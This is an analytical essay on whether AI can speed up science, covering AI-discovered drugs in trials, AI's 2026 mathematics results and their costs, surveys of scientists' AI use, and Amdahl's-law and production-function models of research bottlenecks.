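If Scannell and Bosley are right, drug companies lack cheap tests whose results hold up in patients. More money or more hypotheses alone would not help much, because a company could run more bad tests with the money but would have no good way to choose among the hypotheses. Developing a better test takes a good hypothesis about what causes the disease and then expensive work in people to check it.

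Companies also have little reason to pay for this. When a trial proves that a mechanism works, competitors can design their own molecules to exploit it without having paid for the test that led to the discovery. Companies invest in molecules instead because patents protect them much better. In 2018, around 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials based on laboratory tests that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considers inadequate.

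### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

Scannell expected AI to help mainly with chemistry and to have only a modest effect on the industry's productivity in the near term. He argued that for diseases without good treatments, the data are too poor to train accurate models, because the data come from the same tests that fail to predict which treatments work.

Early results fit this fairly well. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. Only ten had finished phase 2, and four of those had passed, which is about average. Roland (2026) found the same pattern in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, which compared small companies that used AI with similar companies that did not. Drugs from the AI group passed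 phase 1 in 75% of cases, substantially more often than the others, but did no better in phase 2. Too few drugs had finished phase 3 to compare.

It makes sense that AI's advantage would be limited to phase 1. Drugs often fail there because they are toxic or the body breaks them down too quickly, and software can learn to avoid such molecules from decades of chemical data. In phase 2, drugs usually fail because the hypothesis about the disease was wrong. Most of the AI programmes that Roland describes designed a molecule against a known target, so AI had not contributed to that hypothesis. Better results in phase 1 alone would save only about 7% of the cost of a drug, as the table above shows.

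The results from these ten drugs make it unlikely that AI has doubled the success rate in phase 2. If it had raised the rate from 36% to 72%, there would be only a 3% chance of four or fewer successes. An improvement from 36% to 50% could easily have gone unnoticed, because detecting it reliably would take about 95 completed programmes. These drugs also came from AI systems much weaker than today's. Drugs designed by 2026 systems will not have phase 2 results for several years.

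Rentosertib is a better test of AI's hypotheses, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a phase 2a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

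That result is promising because patients with this disease normally get steadily worse. But the ranges of uncertainty overlap (a gain of 11 to 186 millilitres on the drug, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 on placebo). The trial's main purpose was to check safety, and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. Small trials like this often give misleading results. Recursion, another AI drug company, reported encouraging brain scans from an early trial of its leading drug in 2024, then dropped the drug in 2025 when longer follow-up did not confirm them.

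No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by the autumn of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA expects to rule on in early 2027. Even if the FDA approves it, people will disagree about whether AI discovered it. Its inventors at Nimbus used both physics-based simulations and machine learning. They also knew that the target was promising, and another company's drug against the same protein won approval in 2022. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computers can help design a molecule, but almost none that AI can work out what causes a disease.

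Some AI-discovered drugs have clearly failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Most conventional drugs for ALS have failed too, so this failure is weak evidence about AI in particular.

### Five drugs for liver fibrosis

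Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a small experiment at Stanford University that compared an AI's hypotheses with an expert's. Gary Peltz was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He chose two based on the literature and his decades of experience. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's three blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate.

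Five drugs are weak evidence that the AI chooses better than the expert. Suppose the two were equally good, and two of the five drugs were bound to work. There are ways to choose two drugs out of five that number ten in total, and in three of them both drugs are the AI's picks, so luck alone would produce this result 30% of the time. Google DeepMind also built the system and chose which results to include in its essay, and it would probably have left out a laboratory where all the AI's picks failed.

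The drugs have also passed only an early test. Its value depends on how well results in liver cells predict results in patients, which is the weakness Scannell and Bosley describe. Still, the experiment is a good model for larger ones. If laboratories tested a few hundred drugs, some picked by AI and some by experts, without knowing which were which, they could measure how much AI improves the choice of hypotheses. They could also include some candidates the AI ranked low, to check whether its ranking predicts the results.

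### Can better candidates shorten the trials?

According to Sertkaya and colleagues, an average drug takes almost ten years from the start of laboratory work to approval. Laboratory and animal work takes about two and a half years, trials take almost six, and FDA review takes more than one. If AI did all the laboratory work overnight, more than seven years would remain.

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, concludes that AI barely affects the steps that determine how fast biomedical research moves. Researchers spend years recruiting patients, and they wait for grants, for ethics approvals, for cells to grow and for mice to age. Blekhman contrasts this with a forecast by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

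In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to see any effect. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many. A phase 3 trial could then shrink from 630 patients to about 160. If costs fell in proportion, that would save about $116 million per approved drug, more than would be saved by cutting the cost of laboratory work in half.

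Some drugs have already moved through trials quickly. The FDA approved imatinib, a treatment for a type of leukaemia, in 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it and before any phase 3 trial had finished. The drug blocks a protein made by a single faulty gene that drives the disease, and most patients responded so strongly that the effect was clear without a large trial. But researchers had first spotted the chromosome fault behind that gene in 1960. The trials were quick because four decades of biology had produced an unusually good hypothesis, and many common diseases have no single cause of this kind.

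Even a more effective drug must also be tested on a minimum number of people to check its safety. If none of 630 patients has a particular side effect, researchers can be fairly confident that it affects fewer than about 1 in 200 people. With 160 patients, they can only rule out side effects that affect more than about 1 in 50. Under international guidelines, companies should test drugs that people take for years against diseases that are not life-threatening on about 1,500 people in total, at least 100 of them for a full year. AI may predict some side effects, but regulators would need a long record of correct predictions before they relaxed these guidelines.

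Some of the delay comes from how companies organize trials rather than from biology or safety. Roland found that development in 2025 took as long as at any time in the past decade, partly because companies recruited patients slowly and left longer gaps between trials. Deloitte reports that phase 3 trials took 12% longer in 2024. During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies and regulators agreed on trial plans beforehand and moved much faster, but they have mostly returned to their earlier practices. Regulators could bring back some of the pandemic methods without any advance in AI.

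Companies also compete for trial patients, especially in cancer, where many want to test similar drugs on the same people. Trials of drugs that were never going to work take up patients who could have joined other trials. Better early tests would screen out more of these drugs, so other trials could find patients faster, even trials of drugs chosen without those tests.

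## What has AI achieved where research needs no laboratory?

Mathematicians need no patients, cell cultures or telescopes, and a computer can check a proof written out in full detail at almost no cost. If slow and expensive tests hold AI back in medicine, AI should do far better in mathematics, as it did in 2026.

### The record in 2026

In February, mathematicians gave AI systems ten research problems that they had kept unpublished so that none would be in the models' training data. Google DeepMind's Aletheia did best, solving six in the week allowed. By autumn, AI was settling questions that had been open for decades.

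In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time, which means the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether this could happen.

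On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems at once. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. One paper came close to the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur, and Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the ones that matter lie on the centre line of a certain strip. OpenAI's model proved that the outer quarter of the strip, an eighth on each side, contains no zeros. Mathematicians had previously been able to exclude only a thin sliver.

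Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October and had a computer-checkable version the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle around, and human mathematicians settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

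Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Lean's own checker and four independently written ones accepted every part. The communities that maintain Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after its release.

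djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure how unusual all this was by ranking problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months before early December, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. On these figures, the recent pace was at least 68 times the earlier average.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that refute a general claim) made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI is not mostly good at finding counterexamples, even though a machine can search through so many cases. The count covers only questions somebody has already stated, so it can't measure mathematicians' progress in inventing concepts and deciding what is worth asking.

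The change was also very recent. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found only weak evidence of it. AI had helped solve three problems from five well-known lists. The number of new combinatorics papers had roughly doubled between January and July, but nobody could say how valuable the additional papers were.

P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open in early December. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) recounts that in late November Anthropic released a proof of a related problem, which computer scientists had treated as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, responded that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof for P versus NP was not far off. Lance Fortnow, another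 complexity theorist, sees no good approach, and in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) he stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". Both believe the answer is no and disagree only about how far away the proof is. The year's other results don't help much in judging who is right, because nobody knows in advance how hard an idea will be to find.

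### Nine loops

Physicists use scattering amplitudes to predict what happens when particles collide. They approximate an amplitude by adding corrections called loops, and the work grows exponentially with each additional loop. Lance Dixon's team took 12 years to extend the calculation for six particles from three loops to eight, in a simplified theory that physicists use to try out new methods.

In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work in the field, challenged AI companies to solve one of its unsolved problems, and two physicists at Anthropic chose the ninth loop. Zhang (2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that they gave a publicly available Claude model a one-sentence description of the problem and asked only for progress reports every few hours. Claude used a method that Dixon and others had developed, which starts with a large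 set of candidate functions and uses physical laws to narrow them down. It did the whole calculation in two independent ways, which agreed on more than 100,000 coefficients, and Dixon then verified the result. Each calculation cost between $1,000 and $2,000.

For *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) set out to find a problem that physicists already knew in principle how to solve, but that was hard because of the amount of computation. The calculation is therefore little evidence of whether AI can supply new hypotheses. It also needed no new instrument, only someone with the time and skill to carry out a difficult procedure without mistakes. Another group got most of the way at about the same time with much less help from AI.

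The language model accounted for at least 90% of the computing bill, according to 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026). The calculation itself accounted for the rest, though von Hippel had expected it to need a great deal of computing power. Anthropic paid von Hippel for the time spent writing about the result, as the post discloses, but the model is public, so other physicists can try similar problems and would soon notice an exaggeration.

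### What the results cost

| Result | Date in 2026 | Time | Money, agents or people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem | September | 88 hours, plus 17 for the Lean version | About $6.5 million at list prices |
| Nine-loop amplitude | September | Several days | $1,000 to $2,000 for each of two routes |
| Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | September | 11 days | Dozens of agents, one researcher |
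| OpenAI's 372 problems | October | About 3 hours of computing each | Very roughly $100 to $1,000 each |
| Computer-checked classification of finite simple groups | October | 24 days | Dozens of agents, directed by staff |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | About six weeks | One mathematician working with Claude |

Companies usually report only what their successes cost, which makes the cheapest results look cheaper than they were. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems and said the tokens (the fragments of text for which AI companies charge) needed to find them cost roughly $2,000 (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) took this to be the price of each solution and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent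 the same amount on without success.

For the October release, OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, or 9%. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the whole effort cost roughly $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, counting failures. Even the higher figure is roughly a month's pay for a mathematician. The result on the zeros of the zeta function probably cost much more, because OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure.

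The Navier–Stokes proof used about 130 billion tokens of output. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried that week would have cost a customer $15 million. At that rate, the proof would have cost about $6.5 million. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company paid. These figures exclude the cost of training the models.

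OpenAI also had outside information that the 88 hours don't reflect. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, making heavy use of AI, before they had a breakthrough in mid-August. OpenAI started on 1 September after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. Such a rumour is valuable because it gives a team reason to think that an attempt is likely to succeed. OpenAI says nobody there saw the pair's work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

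The results on Fermat's Last Theorem and finite simple groups are different, because mathematicians had already proved both and the agents translated the proofs into Lean. Such work used to be extremely slow. Thomas Hales's project to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took from 2003 to 2014. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's agents finished translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 24 days for the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills about 15,000 pages. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. So AI has made mathematical proofs faster to check, as well as producing more of them.

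People still have to understand the results, and this remains hard work. A prose version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Maier wrote two days after the release that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from beginning to end. A shorter version appeared on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports successful checks of it, but at 76,000 lines it is still a lot to read. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, had warned in July of "proof indigestion". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas in them. For now, the time that qualified people have for this work may limit what mathematics gains from AI.

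### Was mathematics short of hypotheses, or did cheap tests help AI?

One explanation for the record is that mathematics lacked good hypotheses and AI supplied them. Expensive tests can't have delayed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians would have read any serious proof at once. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive step. Mathematicians had used an older technique, Stepanov's method, to prove a similar statement in a different setting. The method uses polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity, meaning that they equal zero many times over at the same point. Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, and Claude's idea was a way to imitate it.

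Many of the ideas in OpenAI's solutions already existed. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), likes to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He was stunned to find this favourite trick in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". This fits Weitzman's view that research is short of the ability to work through combinations of old ideas. If Weitzman is right, AI might relieve that shortage in chemistry or biology too.

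The other explanation is that AI got good at mathematics because the tests are nearly free. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a huge number of problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This is easy when a computer can check the answers. Cheap tests also let a company accept a low success rate. Trying 4,000 candidates to get 372 results costs $4 million at $1,000 each, but it would cost $152 billion at $38 million each, the average cost of taking one drug candidate as far as it gets.

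AI seems to do less well at research that needs no laboratory but has no automatic check, which is some evidence that its successes depend on such checks and not only on good hypotheses. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Recent tests by METR found similar weaknesses, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only a few tasks, and the scores depend on the judgment of particular people, but they make it hard to argue that AI does well wherever research needs no equipment.

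In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Schwartz (2026) describes a similar weakness. Schwartz built a toolkit with Claude for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. A program can check whether such calculations are right, but not whether anybody needs them. The connections Claude found were often correct but unremarkable until experts in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about.

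Easy testing isn't enough by itself, though. METR's August study found no clear acceleration in seven optimisation problems where a computer can score each attempt or check a proof. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, plays 20,000 games against a fixed opponent to test each new version, and it kept improving at about the same rate. Reports of software flaws, by contrast, rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. To explain the difference, METR suggests that people may have spent much more on finding flaws, that some problems may suit language models better, or that companies may keep their best optimisations secret. The study predates the autumn's mathematical results, so newer models may since have sped up progress on these problems.

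Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

- Laboratories could run a much larger version of the liver fibrosis experiment. A clearly higher hit rate for AI than for experts would mean that its ability to form hypotheses carries over from mathematics to a field with expensive tests.
- Researchers could take the checking tools away from a model and count how many of its first answers to new problems are right. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, yet four days later OpenAI had withdrawn just three of the 372 and repaired 14. If few more errors turn up, the model's own judgment is already good, and filtering matters less than it seems.
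- Companies could publish their failed attempts. If newer models need far fewer attempts for problems of the same difficulty, they are forming better hypotheses rather than just testing more of them.

On present evidence, both explanations seem partly right. Mathematics was short of good hypotheses before AI arrived, and AI learned to supply them in large part because they could be tested cheaply. Success in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to biology, where AI may never get enough feedback to learn which hypotheses are good.

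### An enzyme system found in old data

Some biology needs no new experiments, at least to begin with. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists have adapted for editing genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person if an agent does as much in an hour as a biologist. As with Landsat's images, other people had already paid for the data, so the only cost of the search was computing.

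The discovery may not have been entirely the agents' own. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The dispute matters here because an AI needs a much weaker hypothesis of its own to search for something that people already suspect is there. The agents' instructions and records would show how much people directed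 the search.

In early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did. A database can show that a group of genes exists and resembles a known system, but biologists have to make the enzymes and see how they act in a test tube or a living cell to learn the group's function.

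## How much can AI speed up research if experiments stay slow?

In mathematics, AI has sped up nearly every step from posing a question to checking the proof. Most other scientists still have to grow cells, recruit patients or collect samples, and AI mainly speeds up the work between those steps. Surveys and one large trial show how much that has helped so far, and economists have modeled how much it could help later.

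### What scientists report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They also sorted 15 million exchanges with Google's model Gemini and listed more than 2,600 specialized models, such as those that forecast weather or predict protein structures. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They said it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

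About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already exclude checking time, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checking keeps a little over five.

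A growing backlog of untested hypotheses doesn't prove that testing limits the pace of research. Suppose a laboratory used to form 10 hypotheses a year and test all of them, and with AI it forms 30 and tests 12. Its backlog grows by 18 a year, although it runs more tests than before and can choose them from a longer list. The backlog is a loss only if some of the hypotheses in it are worth testing, and its size doesn't show how many are.

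The survey has other weaknesses. Hall points out that the team recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In a trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do a total of 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the size of the misjudgment is a good reason not to take the seven hours literally. Even an accurate figure for time saved would not show whether scientists made more advances.

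Records of AI use don't depend on memory, but they measure activity rather than results. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on an OpenAI plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists looking for a new direction often asked AI what to investigate, but those with a specific question usually supplied the idea themselves and asked AI to refine or judge it. They asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, mostly because research tasks would take less time.

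Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) compares scientists' use of Claude with how researchers spend their time. It covers 207,049 sessions from August and September 2026. The table combines figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) and Park's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a summary for Korean software developers. Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing and running programs.

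| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |

Anthropic also asked 528 scientists which activities mattered most to their results. They ranked forming hypotheses first and gathering data second, the two activities in the table for which scientists use AI least. Some of the gap may come from Anthropic's labelling, since a scientist can form a hypothesis during a session labelled as data analysis. The labelling software identified the right task in only 69% of test cases, although Park notes that the results for broad categories hardly changed when Anthropic kept only the highest-confidence labels.

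The shares in the table leave out teaching, reviewing and other duties, which take up an estimated 63% of researchers' time. A scientist with a 45-hour week would have only about 16 hours for research. Seven more hours would be a large increase, if they came from those other duties.

### Do scientists who use AI produce more?

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu, Li and Evans searched 41 million natural science papers for signs of AI methods. They found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier. But research that used AI covered an almost 5% narrower range of topics, and papers that built on the same AI study cited each other less. Hao and colleagues suggest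 that AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data. Similarly, scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' study reported a shift towards safer questions. We would expect these results if new data are expensive and AI makes old data easy to reuse.

The threefold difference in papers is probably much larger than the effect of AI. Scientists who adopt a new method early may have more money, students or energy than their colleagues, and would have published more even without it.

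Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) avoids this problem with a randomized trial. Researchers recruited 960 quantitative social scientists who did not regularly use coding agents, gave a random 400 of them two free months of Claude Code, and followed everyone for six months. The scientists with free access started 14% more projects than the others. *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they also submitted or posted 3.5% more papers, but the uncertainty range was from a 6.4% fall to a 14.5% rise. An AI grader rated the two groups' papers about equally good.

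The trial also followed 248 social scientists who had taken up coding agents on their own, and they posted 27% more papers than the rest. The gap between 27% and 3.5% suggests that much of AI users' advantage comes from who they are rather than from the tools. The comparison in *Nature* has the same weakness, because its AI users also chose to use AI.

However, the trial can't rule out a large benefit from AI, because free access increased its use only modestly. Among scientists with free access, 42% used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. For robustness checks, the figures were 39% and 28%. If free access turned only one scientist in ten into a user, and AI raised that person's output by 40%, the group's average output would rise by only 4%. Six months is also a short time to start a project and submit a paper on it. Slow laboratory work can't explain the result, since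 these scientists mostly work with existing data.

### A hypothesis in two days

The best-known case of AI finding a hypothesis quickly comes from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team studied pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside virus-like particles, and wanted to know how the same piece could turn up in many species. After most of a decade, they found that the pieces make their own shells but take their tails from various viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter. Before publishing this, Penadés put the question to Google's Co-Scientist, the system later used to pick drugs for liver fibrosis. Within two days it produced five hypotheses and ranked the team's answer first.

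However, Co-Scientist had access to a paper the team published in 2023, which showed that the pieces take tails from viruses. The remaining step was to recognize that the tails could come from viruses that infect different species. That step was still useful, and Penadés has said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years of work.

But he recognised the right answer only because his team had already done the experiments. Another laboratory would have had five plausible hypotheses and no way to tell which was correct without running the experiments itself. Co-Scientist's two days covered only forming hypotheses, while the team's decade also included testing them. Suppose the team spent six of those ten years finding the right hypothesis and four confirming it. With Co-Scientist's answer on the second day, the work would have taken about four years instead of ten, a 2.5-fold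 speedup.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl used the same reasoning in 1967 to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. Say that a project takes one unit of time, that AI can help with a share *p* of it, and that AI makes this part *a* times as fast. The part that AI helps with now takes *p*/*a*, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The project as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

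1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*a*).

However large *a* becomes, this can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). The table shows the result for different values.

| Share of time AI can help with | AI makes it 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |

If AI can help only with the statistics at the end of a long field study, which might be 5% of the work, even a perfect AI could save only that 5%. Another project might need 60 weeks of reading, design, analysis and writing, and 40 weeks of experiments. If AI does everything except the experiments ten times as fast, the project falls from 100 weeks to 46. Making AI ten times faster again would save only about five more weeks.

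AI also makes faster experiments more valuable. Before AI, halving the time for experiments would have shortened this project by a fifth, from 100 weeks to 80. With AI, it shortens the project by more than two fifths, from 46 weeks to 26.

The law also lets us estimate how the seven hours saved in the survey would affect output. Seven hours is about 16% of a 45-hour week. If scientists spread the saved time evenly over all their work, they would get through 45 ÷ 38, or about 1.18, times as much, which is a worthwhile gain but far from a transformation.

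All this describes the time one project takes. A scientist waiting for mice to age can start another project, so if a laboratory has enough cages, its output may rise by more than the speed of any one project.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Amdahl's law assumes that every advance needs a fixed amount of experimental work. Economists often use a more flexible formula, the constant-elasticity production function, in which one input can partly replace another:

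*Y* = [*s* *T*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *s*) *E*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is research output, *T* is the amount of thinking, *E* is the amount of experimental work, *s* is the weight of thinking, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *T*<sup>*s*</sup> times *E*<sup>1−*s*</sup>. The table uses *s* = 0.6 and starts with *T* and *E* both at 1. AI then multiplies *T* while *E* stays at 1.

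| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 8.3 | 39 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 16 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 5.3 | 41 | No ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives the same numbers as Amdahl's law, but for a different reason. Under Amdahl's law, scientists use the time they save to do more experiments. In this formula, they can't do more experiments, but they can partly make up for that by thinking more.

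For a tenfold increase in thinking, the elasticity makes only a moderate difference. It matters much more once thinking becomes almost unlimited, because the maximum speedup is 2.5-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and 39-fold at 0.8. Economists who agree about what AI can do today may therefore disagree widely about what a much better AI would do for science. Nobody has measured this elasticity well for research, but the lasting damage that fires did to laboratories suggests that it is low in experimental fields.

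Agrawal and colleagues multiply the productivities of their four research stages, which implies the optimistic case, an elasticity of one. In their model, if AI makes design 100 times as productive, science as a whole becomes 100 times as productive, even if testing and the other stages don't improve.

That result depends partly on a simplification. Agrawal and colleagues model a team's chance of finding a good idea as 1 − *e*<sup>−β*A*</sup>, where β is the team's productivity in forming ideas and *A* is the stock of existing knowledge. When this chance is small, it is close to β*A*, so they use that simpler expression. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of finding a good idea. If AI makes it ten times as productive at this stage, the simple version gives a 100% chance, while the full version gives 65%. If AI makes it 100 times as productive, the simple version gives an impossible 1,000%, while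 the full version gives just under 100%. Because the chance can't exceed 100%, a team that already succeeds 10% of the time can gain at most a factor of ten from this stage, however good the AI is.

Agrawal and colleagues don't expect explosive growth either. They would consider a doubling of economic growth, from 2% to 4%, transformational, and they warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold back overall progress for a long time.

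The "weak links" model of Charles Jones and Tonetti, in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another, gives a more cautious estimate. Economic growth eventually speeds up as machines take over more tasks, but very gradually. According to Agrawal and colleagues, output is only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% above after 40.

They also cite a calculation by Jones that output would rise by only 50% if AI did all cognitive labour in unlimited amounts. Cognitive labour, meaning paid work done with the mind, accounts for roughly a third of the economy. An elasticity of 0.5 gives exactly this figure, because a weight of one third on cognitive work puts the ceiling at 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3), or 1.5 times current output. A laboratory where thinking has a weight of 60% has a ceiling of 2.5, as in the table.

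Jones's 50% ceiling is best read as the gain from unlimited thinking alone, with the other two thirds of the economy unchanged. If that thinking led to better robots or cheaper energy, the remaining tasks would improve too and the ceiling would rise.

I think both kinds of model can apply to the same laboratory. When AI speeds up a task, it saves time only on that task, so the savings from different tasks add up and eventually reach a limit. Better hypotheses make every later experiment more productive, so those gains multiply. For example, doubling the share of experiments that succeed would halve the number a laboratory needs for its next discovery, while writing papers twice as fast would leave that number unchanged.

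### Anthropic's scenarios

The Anthropic report, whose lead authors are Hermle, Benjamin Jones and Althoff, applies a model of this kind to individual fields. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the report holds the research budget constant, and Park notes that its results are scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts. The Chinese outlet 新智元 gives the fullest account of those assumptions in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026).

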